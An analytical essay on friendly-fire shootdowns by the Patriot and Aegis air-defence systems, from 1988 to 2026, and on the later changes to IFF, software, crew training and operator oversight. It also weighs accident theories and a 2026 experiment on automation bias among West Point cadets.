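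In a larger team, one person can follow friendly aircraft while another watches for missiles and a third talks to headquarters, whereas two people under attack have to neglect something. But Hawley required the center to understand the situation well enough to make more accurate decisions, and to make them in time.

Both shootdowns in 2003 gave reason for caution about relying on a team at battalion headquarters. A battalion command post had given the order that destroyed the F/A-18, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had such poor communications that a headquarters team could have done little to help it in time. The Navy's combat information center was also an odd model, since the specialists in the Vincennes's center had spread a false report instead of catching it. A bigger team makes better decisions only if its members have independent information and check one another's reports.

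It is unclear how much of the center the Army kept after the test. DOT&E's reports on Patriot for 2007, 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2017 do not mention it. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had modified Patriot's chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions, but he did not name the center or say who provided the oversight.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a more recent description of a Patriot crew when he spoke about the soldiers who defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025. In The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched*, he describes a tactical director sitting beside an early warning operator, with five people inside a vehicle and five outside. This group is larger than the pair in the van but much smaller than a cruiser's team.

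### The Integrated Battle Command System

In 2007 Hawley mentioned both the center and a planned successor, an integrated battle command system for all the Army's air defences. In the older arrangement, a Patriot battery uses its own radar to find, track and attack targets. The Integrated Battle Command System sends data from different kinds of radar to a shared operations center, which can direct a launcher to fire at a target that the battery's own radar may not have detected.

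The Army demonstrated this in November 2015, when a Patriot interceptor destroyed a low-flying cruise missile target. The data came from a Sentinel, a separate type of air-defence radar, and reached Patriot through the new system. DOT&E reports that in a second test in April 2016, Patriot destroyed a ballistic missile target with one interceptor and a cruise missile target on the second attempt.

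These tests measured whether the system could hit enemy weapons, but the design may also help protect friendly aircraft. The two batteries that reported a missile on 2 April 2003 had the same kind of radar, so their agreement was weak evidence that the missile was real. A different type of radar, working on different frequencies, is much less likely to make the same mistake. If a Patriot reports a missile and a Sentinel that should be able to see it reports nothing, or reports an aircraft, the crew has reason to hesitate.

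The crew gets this benefit only if the system shows the disagreement. Software that merges several radars' reports into one track with one label could hide the disagreement, and would then send a wrong label to every battery at once. The Vincennes had a similar problem when Aegis merged two ships' tracks of the airliner and changed its track number without alerting anyone.

### From Mode IV to Mode 5

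The Army's first advice on identification relied on procedures more than equipment. The lessons-learned briefing that Government Executive described in July 2003 found that electronic identification had "low reliability" and too many points of failure. It recommended measures such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. A pilot can follow a safe corridor even if the aircraft's transponder is broken, so this measure would have helped the Tornado. It works less well when an aircraft is damaged, lost or short of fuel and cannot stay in the corridor.

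The briefing also described IFF failures in earlier exercises, when so many stations interrogated the same aircraft that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. A worried crew that keeps interrogating a track can therefore make it harder for everyone to get a reply.

The Defense Science Board recommended finding and fixing the faults in Mode IV. On 11 February 2004, its members also heard from the National Security Agency about Mode IV's security and from a Navy engineer about the development of Mode 5, its newer encrypted replacement. The board lists these briefings but does not give their contents.

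The replacement took a long time because it involved every aircraft, ship and battery. A new interrogator gets no Mode 5 reply from an aircraft that still carries only the old equipment. The main public dates are these:

- In 2014, DOT&E wrote that the services were installing software so that units could share Mode 5 identifications over Link 16, the main American data link for tracks. They also planned to improve "lethal interrogation" by Patriot and Aegis, a last query before a weapon is fired.
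- In 2015 and 2016, the Army tested Mode 5 improvements in PDB-8. The early version interrogated aircraft too often and identified them less well than PDB-7 had, so the Army rewrote that part of the software.
- In 2019, DOT&E still listed the replacement of Mode IV with Mode 5 on the F-22, one of the Air Force's most advanced fighters, as part of an upgrade under way.

The excessive interrogation in PDB-8 is worrying because it could have recreated the overloading that the Army described in 2003. The Army found the problem in testing.

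Mode 5 would not have saved the Tornado if its transponder had no power. Whether it could have saved the F/A-18 depends on which account is right. If the radars were following the aircraft, a reliable reply could have exposed the mistake, provided someone interrogated a track already labelled as a missile. If they were following a false track, there may have been no aircraft at that position to reply.

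### A better shared picture

A battery could also use Link 16 to receive data on aircraft that other radars and controllers had already identified. DOT&E's *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2005) describes a flight test that November in which a battery running PDB-6 successfully sent its tracking data over Link 16 to a wider missile-defence command network, although the interceptor missed its target.

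During the PDB-6 operational test, the Army also linked Patriot with other real and simulated air-defence systems. DOT&E found in the 2007 edition of the same report that the systems worked together markedly better than in the last such demonstration, in 2002, though some problems remained.

For years, however, the Army could not properly rehearse the situation that led to the loss of the F/A-18. It had only one simulator that could feed artificial targets into a real Patriot system, so it could test only one battery at a time. The Army bought a second simulator after the war, and the PDB-6.5 test of 2009 and 2010 was the first operational test in which a battalion command post received a combined picture from two batteries.

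Some of the obstacles to sharing data may have been rules rather than equipment. In a March 2004 briefing, the Defense Science Board heard about a ban on moving data in and out of the war zone and about Pentagon regulations that limited how systems matched one another's tracks.

### Teaching crews to question the label

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set out the most detailed plan for training in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. They explain why drills prepare crews poorly for fighting. In an air battle, the right next step depends on what the crew has just learned, and several sequences of steps may lead to a good result. A soldier could pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

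They proposed building the training around simulated battles instead:

1. Instructors study the job as crews do it now and list the decisions it demands.
2. They write events into a scenario that force the crew to make those decisions.
3. An expert watches the crew and stops it from repeating mistakes unnoticed.
4. Afterwards, the expert explains why each decision was good or bad, and the crew tries again.

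Hawley and colleagues found that after about three uses, trainees recognise a training scenario and start trying to beat it. The Defense Science Board's "unbriefed surprises" have a similar weakness, because if instructors simply add a Tornado with no IFF reply to the course, crews will learn to recognise it. The next mistake may involve a drone, a damaged airliner or something nobody has thought of, so crews need varied examples and an understanding of why the software goes wrong.

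Crews also need to know how reliable the software is, but research that Hawley and colleagues cite suggests that knowing this has limited benefits. Automation that is right less than about 75% of the time may be worse than none. Very reliable automation is also dangerous because operators stop checking it. Hawley and colleagues wanted developers to be "brutally honest" with crews, but doubted that even well-prepared operators could always tell when to trust the system.

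By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right. Its courses included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors encouraged trainees to query the system about a track's classification and identification, and showed them how. This was an improvement on teaching crews to trust the software without question. But he judged that most of the changes were additions to old courses, and that the Army had not adopted the new approaches he and others had recommended. Adding the 2003 incidents to an old course is close to what his laboratory had warned against in 2006.

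The equipment limited the training too. The test office had suggested using the new simulators for training as well as tests, and in 2006 it recommended upgrading them to represent IFF. That recommendation was still open in 2010. Until the Army carried it out, crews could not use these simulators to practise dealing with a missing IFF reply, which was the most important piece of missing evidence in the Tornado case.

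### How long a crew trains

Hawley and colleagues also compared how long American soldiers took to qualify with how long it took in two similar jobs. Their Army figures are estimates from 2005 and early 2006, based on conversations with people who knew the courses.

| Job | Courses | Time in the unit before qualifying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 4 months | As little as 4 months | About 8 months |
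| US enlisted Patriot operator | 19 weeks, more than half on maintenance | As little as 4 months | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | 15 months | At least 16 months | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller on long-distance routes | 4 months | 2 to 3 years | 28 to 40 months |

By one rule of thumb, a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to reach the lowest level of expertise. An officer who spent all eight months practising air battles, at 40 hours a week, would get about 1,400 hours. The enlisted operator gets less. Under half of the 19-week course dealt with fighting the air battle, which is at most 380 hours, and four months in the unit adds at most another 700 or so.

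The comparison is good evidence that the American course was short, but it does not show how long the course should be. The 5,000-hour figure comes from general research on skill, and nobody had tested it on Patriot crews. The Israeli total includes the time needed to turn an enlisted operator into an officer, three months of which is basic officer training. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either benchmark was the right length, and they had no figures showing that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

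How crews qualify may matter as much as how long they train. Israeli operators take periodic practical exams after they qualify, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically. Air traffic controllers work under a mentor who must judge them ready before they direct traffic alone. US Army training before 2003, by Hawley's account, concentrated on certifying crews so that they could join the duty rotation. His laboratory wanted certification to depend on how crews performed in whole simulated battles of known difficulty, with the same standard in the schools and the units.

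By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened its courses or its unit training, and Hawley wrote that soldiers still left hands-on jobs before they became truly proficient. For example, DOT&E's *Patriot* (2013) reports that before the PDB-7 test of 2012, the Army moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to other units that were about to deploy. The deploying units urgently needed them, but the unit they left had to test a complicated new release with many beginners.

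Hawley's laboratory had suggested giving some Patriot soldiers a career path like that of Army aviation's warrant officers, who keep flying while other officers move on to staff jobs and commands. Those soldiers could then stay at the controls for years. Caine's account of 2025 suggests that young officers still held the critical post of tactical director. In 2003, a tactical director gave the order that led to the F/A-18's loss. Caine asked his audience to imagine the tactical director as a first lieutenant, aged 25 or 26. Such soldiers may be experienced, since he said they had deployed to the Middle East "over and over again", but no officer of that age can have had a long career in the job.

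### Why equipment changed faster than training

Hawley convincingly attributes the slow progress to bureaucracy. When an Army test exposes faulty equipment, the programme manager has to produce a "get well" plan before the Army will release the equipment, and an independent evaluator follows the work. When a test exposes poor training, responsibility lies with the command that runs the schools and the commands that own the units. The evaluator could tell those commands about the problem but believed it had no authority to demand a plan, so training faults, unlike software faults, often had no deadline and no one assigned to fix them.

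The changes to software and training also affected each other. DOT&E found in 2007 that the PDB-6 software increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Such software can reduce safety if training doesn't keep up.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to oversee and control the system's major actions in wars where Patriot might have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time. The software did not necessarily give them that control. In 2017 Hawley still described automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. The known changes gave operators better screens, more reasons to doubt a label and more supervision from above. These changes help operators stop a bad shot, but do not let them tell the software, for instance, to apply a stricter test to missile tracks along a busy air route.

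### What an extra check costs

Each of the human checks takes time. An operator who queries a label needs a few seconds to read the answer, and a battalion team needs longer because its members have to talk to each other. The delay may not matter when the target is an aircraft that is still far away, but when it is a ballistic missile, the delay can leave no time to intercept it.

A calculation can show when a check is worth the delay. Suppose that without the check, Patriot would fire at *F* friendly aircraft and engage *M* enemy missiles. The check prevents a share *q* of the mistaken shots, but the delay makes Patriot lose a share *r* of its chances to engage missiles. The check therefore saves *qF* aircraft and lets through *rM* missiles, and these numbers are equal when *r* = *qF*/*M*.

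In 2003, there were two mistaken shootdowns (*F*) and nine missiles (*M*). A check that caught half the mistakes would have saved one aircraft, but that benefit would have been cancelled if the delay had let one of the nine missiles (11%) through. With 90 missiles and the same two mistakes, letting about 1% through would cancel it. The same delay could therefore be sensible in a war like the invasion of Iraq but dangerous in a heavy missile raid.

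This calculation counts an aircraft and a missile as equal losses, so commanders would have to adjust the threshold for what each battery protects. It also assumes that they can estimate *r*, which requires tests with real crews under time pressure.

Outside experts disagreed about how much delay was acceptable. Philip Coyle, the former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding too much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, hoped the shootdowns would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. Neither gave figures, and they may have had different threats in mind.

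The Army could avoid some of the delay by checking aircraft earlier. An electronic IFF query takes a fraction of a second, and a shared air picture can mark an aircraft as friendly many minutes before it turns towards its base and starts to look like a missile. The crew then already has the evidence when the software labels the aircraft a missile. If the link to the battalion is down or the aircraft's transponder is dead, the crew must judge the label by itself, using its training, in the few seconds that remain.

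## Whether the changes reduced the risk

The Army first tried several of its changes together in the PDB-6 operational test of 2006 and early 2007, and soldiers again engaged friendly aircraft by mistake. Hawley wrote that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Those conditions included lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly. These were test engagements, so nobody died, but the mistakes resembled the ones in Iraq.

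Hawley's team had expected problems after watching the test unit prepare from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The soldiers completed their scheduled training events, but individuals and crews missed their performance goals. The training included too little practice at fighting the air battle, its standards were too low, and the crews learned little from the reviews after each exercise.

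When a badly prepared crew fires at a friendly aircraft, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the cause was the software, the new Fire Coordination Center or the crew's inexperience. Hawley warned that poor training would undermine the test. PDB-6 may well have been safer than the 2003 software, but crews with the training the Army was actually giving still made the same kinds of mistakes with it.

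The Army then had to decide whether to issue the software to units. According to Hawley, the request for a conditional release contained the usual assurances that "all is well with the system" and mostly omitted the problems with crews and training. This was easier to do because the Army, in its testing, classed soldiers' performance as part of system support, separate from the system's own performance. That separation makes little sense for a weapon whose designers expect people to catch the software's errors.

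Hawley is the only public source for what the request contained, and the findings it left out were his own. *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2007), by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, supports part of his account. It reported the shortfall in training and mixed performance against aircraft and cruise missiles, but gave no count of friendly aircraft engaged.

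### What later tests found

The Army ran ground tests of the next release, PDB-6.5, in late 2008. DOT&E's *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2009) reports that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, engaged some it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have attacked. DOT&E did not specify whether any of the wrongly engaged targets represented friendly aircraft. The Army also could not test Mode 5 IFF in those trials, because the Federal Aviation Administration was concerned about one type of signal that the new interrogators could transmit.

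In May 2009 the Army checked its 102 critical tasks for Patriot soldiers against the new software. It confirmed 19 as written, made minor changes to 19, could not test 18 and rewrote the other 46, so soldiers who knew the old tasks would have had to relearn almost half of them.

DOT&E's findings about crews barely changed over the next decade:

| Release | Operational test | What DOT&E found about crews |
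|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006–07 | Some operations needed more expertise than the training standard provided |
| PDB-6.5 | 2009–10 | The system's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training |
| PDB-7 | 2012–13 | Training remained inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-8 | 2016–17 | The long-standing training shortfalls continued, and new problems appeared in how soldiers and equipment worked together |

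The equipment improved in some ways. PDB-6.5 and PDB-7 each performed better than their predecessors against some threats and worse against others. DOT&E judged PDB-8 at least as effective as PDB-7 overall, although the details are in a classified report of April 2018.

The lack of progress on training was partly a choice. DOT&E wrote in its report for 2014, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, that no money was available to fix the training and that management had decided to accept the risk to the next test's results. An untrained crew was also a risk to any pilot flying near a battery.

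By 2014, the Army still had not completed two tests that could have measured this risk more directly. DOT&E had recommended in 2005 that the Army test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions in which it had failed in Iraq. DOT&E also wanted a flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile, which the Army had attempted without success in 2007 and had not completed since. Without these tests, the Army could not know how often Patriot would mistake an aircraft for a missile, even if it knew that Patriot hit missiles more reliably.

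The public may learn even less about the next version. The Army is developing a three-sided radar, LTAMDS, that will cover every direction and share its data through the Integrated Battle Command System. DOT&E's *LTAMDS* lists more operational testing for fiscal year 2026, followed by a classified report.

### The Gettysburg shoots down an F/A-18

Aegis has had a more public test in combat. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a Standard Missile at an F/A-18F that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, Yemeni rebels who were attacking the carrier's group that night. Both aviators ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed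 one or two aircraft lengths behind him.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length from the Navy's investigation, which the Navy released on 4 December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown. The investigation describes causes at three levels, and officials had made proposals relevant to each after the Vincennes case.

| Level | What went wrong in 2024 | Related proposal from 1988 |
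|---|---|---|
| System | The ship's IFF failed on and off, and its Link 16 data link kept dropping out | An IFF range gate that follows the selected track |
| Crew | Sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down, did not follow procedures and did not challenge the captain forcefully | A senior officer to confirm important reports before the captain fires |
| Command | The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that day's strikes | Fuller briefings for ships arriving in the area |

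The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems at the time. Some people called for a cease-fire, but the crew ignored the calls or didn't hear them. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

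The system faults were serious and affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The IFF fault was especially dangerous because the crew didn't know about it. A crew that knows its IFF has failed can discount a missing reply and look for other evidence, but a crew that thinks it is working is slightly more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft that seems not to answer for an enemy. In 2003, the Tornado's transponder probably also failed without warning its crew.

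The separation from the carrier's group probably made the crew's mistake more likely. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had returned to the Red Sea only three days earlier. A crew that had helped plan the strikes would have had a better idea of when the jets were coming back and from where. The Houthis also responded to the strikes sooner than the crew expected.

The investigators still held the Gettysburg's captain responsible. They found that his decision was wrong when judged against all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". This standard is stricter than Admiral Crowe's in 1988, when he judged Captain Rogers by what Rogers believed. Under the newer standard, the correct altitude on the read-outs around Rogers would have counted against him. The Navy replaced the Gettysburg's captain a little more than a month after the shootdown,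 but it redacted the names of those responsible and any punishments, so the public can't tell whether the shootdown was the reason.

The stricter standard may make other captains more careful. But the investigators also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". The Navy's research after 1988 was meant to prevent this by teaching crews to pass on information promptly and correct one another. It is unclear how much of that training this crew received, so one failure in 2024 doesn't show that the training was useless. The Navy has started 15 new training initiatives since the shootdown, which suggests it thought more was needed.

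The captain decided to shoot, so Aegis did not fire by itself. It is unclear from The War Zone's account whether the software or a sailor first labelled the jet a missile, so the case doesn't show whether the crew trusted Aegis too much.

### Two losses that don't count

American forces lost more aircraft to friendly fire in 2026, but current evidence does not show that Patriot or Aegis caused either of the best-known incidents.

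On 2 March, the third day of the American war against Iran, three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six aviators survived. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. CENTCOM, the American headquarters for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a phrase that might suggest a missile battery on the ground. Until an investigation identifies the weapon, the incident can't be used as evidence about Patriot.

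The second loss, on 4 December, was an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected safely and that Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Pentagon's spokesman then announced that the department would use that phrase instead of "friendly fire". The change will make new cases harder to compare with old ones, because anyone searching official records will need to know both terms.

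### Why a before-and-after rate can't settle the question

Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 2003 are too few for a long period without any afterwards to be strong evidence that the changes reduced the risk.

Suppose the risk per friendly sortie never changed. In 2003 there were two mistaken shootdowns in about 41,000 sorties. If another *N* equally risky sorties followed without a shootdown, the chance that both shootdowns would have fallen in the earlier group by luck is

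(41,000 / (41,000 + *N*))²

With another 41,000 sorties, that chance is 25%. It drops below 5% only after about 142,000 more sorties, roughly three and a half air campaigns the size of the one in 2003.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence that the changes worked, because the 2003 war is in the comparison only because of its shootdowns. When people choose a period for its accidents, the next period will usually have fewer, even if nobody changes anything.

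No one publishes a suitable figure for *N*, either. A sortie is comparable only if the aircraft passes within range of a battery whose crew expects missiles and is free to fire. Most peacetime flights don't meet those conditions. After April 2003 the Air Force also kept control over when Patriot could shoot, so that restriction, rather than better software or training, might explain a lack of shootdowns.

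The same difficulty applies to Aegis. The Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns were 36 years apart, but Aegis ships spent most of that time with nobody shooting at them. To judge the risk, we would need to know how many friendly or civilian aircraft flew near a ship while its crew thought it was under attack. That number probably rose sharply just before the Gettysburg fired, because more than 30 American warships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea, according to a Navy officer quoted by The War Zone. The risk per aircraft could have fallen since 1988, stayed the same or risen.

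Tests could provide better evidence by counting wrong labels, which are much more common than shootdowns. If crews using old software mislabelled 40 of 1,000 friendly tracks, and crews using new software mislabelled 20 in the same scenarios, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The Army would need to run the scenarios with ordinary crews and many kinds of friendly aircraft, much as DOT&E recommended in 2005. It would also have to count how many enemy missiles each crew failed to engage, since a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by not firing at all.

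### Are such accidents inevitable?

If the changes only partly reduced the risk, the services may have misunderstood what caused the shootdowns. Researchers who study military accidents have mostly relied on two theories, and Ding offers a third in *Machine Failing*. Each theory leads to a different remedy.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in some systems. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can stop it. Ding cites a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered American missile-warning computers at the same time as a circuit briefly failed. The computers reported a huge Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

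The false F-14 report on the Vincennes fits this theory well. It probably required a stationary range gate, unusual weather and a military aircraft answering from the airport, none of which would have been enough alone. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 also fits, if Hawley's account is right, because a safety measure and automatic mode together turned a routine instruction into a launch.

Under the theory, a system that is both fast and complex also poses a dilemma about who should decide. Its speed requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, but its complexity requires decisions from the people closest to the problem. Each arrangement failed once in 2003. An isolated battery was deciding locally when the Tornado was shot down, and a battalion command post was in control when the F/A-18 was.

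But normal accident theory does not explain the Tornado's loss very well. A normal accident should be hard to foresee, and Army tests had shown years earlier that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. Ding makes a similar objection about the Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran, since specialists already knew about the software error.

If accidents are inevitable, it makes sense to limit the system's opportunities to cause them. A commander might keep it out of crowded airspace, or add a delay so that a misidentification doesn't immediately lead to a launch. The Air Force's restriction of April 2003 was one such limit. These limits work whatever the next fault is, but they also reduce the protection the weapon provides.

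### Could better organisations have prevented them?

Supporters of high-reliability theory are more optimistic. They point to organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, including the US Navy's nuclear submarines and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. These organisations learn from their failures and shift authority up or down the hierarchy to whoever knows most about a problem.

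This theory best explains the Patriot case. Reviews of the 2003 shootdowns blamed the Army's training, but the Army failed to fix it for more than a decade. On the Vincennes, too, a more disciplined team would have checked the aircraft's altitude before the captain turned the firing key.

The Gettysburg case fits the theory poorly, because the cruiser was protecting a nuclear-powered carrier, which the theory's supporters often cite as an example of a safe organisation. Their evidence about carriers is mostly about how well people work together aboard one ship, but this failure also developed between ships that had hardly worked together. A reliable crew on each ship may therefore not be enough if the ships in the group keep changing.

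The theory may also fit almost any accident, because an investigator can almost always find someone who did not follow a procedure or speak up. To test it properly, researchers would have to learn whether crews that avoided accidents had fewer of those lapses, and the public record contains very little about such crews.

Longer training, more stable teams and real authority for junior people to stop a shot would probably have helped in all three cases. These measures are expensive and have to continue for as long as the weapon is in service. They can easily lapse, as training did when the Army decided in 2014 to accept an inadequate level of it.

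### Did the design process shut out the users?

Ding argues that both older theories start too late, because they cover what military organisations do after a system is in service. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that puts 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the earliest stage of development, when engineers settle the basic concept. In the waterfall model, the usual American process, contractors go from written requirements to design, then to coding and testing. Operators mostly give feedback during testing, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

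Ding describes three ways this can lead to accidents. Operators may have confusing displays, nobody may discover how they will really use the system, and known faults may remain because it is too late to fix them cheaply. He applies the argument to the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, and to the destroyer USS John McCain's 2017 collision with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software.

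The argument is strong for the Vincennes's altitude displays, because an engineer had asked for an indicator years earlier and been turned down. It is weaker for the misleading IFF reply, because no public evidence shows that an operator had asked for a different range gate. For Patriot, the argument explains why soldiers received software with known classification errors. It can't explain why nobody loaded the Mode I codes into the battery that shot down the Tornado, or why commanders left the system in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, because those decisions were made in the field.

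The tests after 2003 also count against Ding's theory. Soldiers tried each major release of Patriot's software, and DOT&E repeatedly reported that they weren't trained well enough to use it. The people in charge received this feedback but did not act on it. Getting users' opinions earlier would help only if someone also had the duty and the money to respond.

Ding proposes developing software in short cycles, with operators trying early versions and programmers correcting them. He cites software built this way that the military used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That is one success, and the software did not have to tell friends from enemies. The Navy's experience after the Gettysburg incident is a somewhat closer comparison. Officers praised how quickly contractors corrected Aegis software during the Red Sea fighting, which suggests that short cycles are possible even for a large weapon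 system. But the corrections to the IFF came after a missile had destroyed a jet.

Frequent updates also make more work for crews, who have to learn each new version. The Army rewrote 46 of Patriot's critical tasks for a single release that was smaller than planned. If it had issued software several times a year without improving the training, it might have corrected known errors while its operators fell further behind in learning the system.

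No single theory explains every shootdown. Organisational failure explains most of what went wrong with Patriot, while the Vincennes shootdown resulted more from the ship's displays and an unlucky combination of signals. The Navy and the Army could also combine remedies, since a restriction on firing can take effect within days, as it did in 2003, and protect aircraft during the years it takes to redesign software and train crews.

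### An experiment with West Point cadets

Improving the training makes sense only if training can change how much people trust a machine. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) describe what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Kahn also helped compare Patriot with Aegis in 2024.

Researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from an identical survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which two of the researchers had run in 2022.

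Each participant had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's:

1. They learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail, and practised on five images.
2. They then judged ten more images, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden.
3. After most answers they received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Some of the recommendations were wrong.
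4. They could keep their answer or change it.

The researchers measured automation bias by how often participants switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended. They used the five easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, they estimated that cadets switched 8.3% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as well tested rather than untested, while the description made little difference to civilians.

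This is encouraging, but West Point's training may not be the reason. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice images right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five images are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years later, after many people had become used to AI tools, and they knew more about AI than the civilians did.

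Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They take this as evidence of algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of automated advice. The figures probably don't measure that, because they seem to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right at first, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then appear to have rejected it. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 45% of them, there would have been about 1,580 trials in all. The paper's count is 1,592, which suggests that trials with initial agreement weren't left out. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

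The counting problem is less serious for the automation bias result. Participants could switch to a wrong answer only if they had started with a right one. The cadets started with more right answers, so they had more chances to be misled, but they were misled less often.

The result is harder to apply to Patriot. The cadets faced no incoming missile, and they risked only a wrong answer in a survey they took for a small course bonus. They could also check the AI's advice against the picture, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check the software's label against. Training may teach people to look for contrary evidence, but it can't help much when the equipment provides so little.

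Better software might make the problem worse. The paper cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If PDB-8 produces fewer false tracks than its predecessors, operators will rarely see one on duty, so the Army will need to show them false tracks in training.

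The experiment also measured only errors of commission, whereas the most dangerous error in Patriot's automatic mode is one of omission, failing to stop a launch. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying sergeants, more experienced officers and whole teams next. For air defence, the most useful study would measure how often real crews stop a system in time when it is about to fire at a friendly aircraft.
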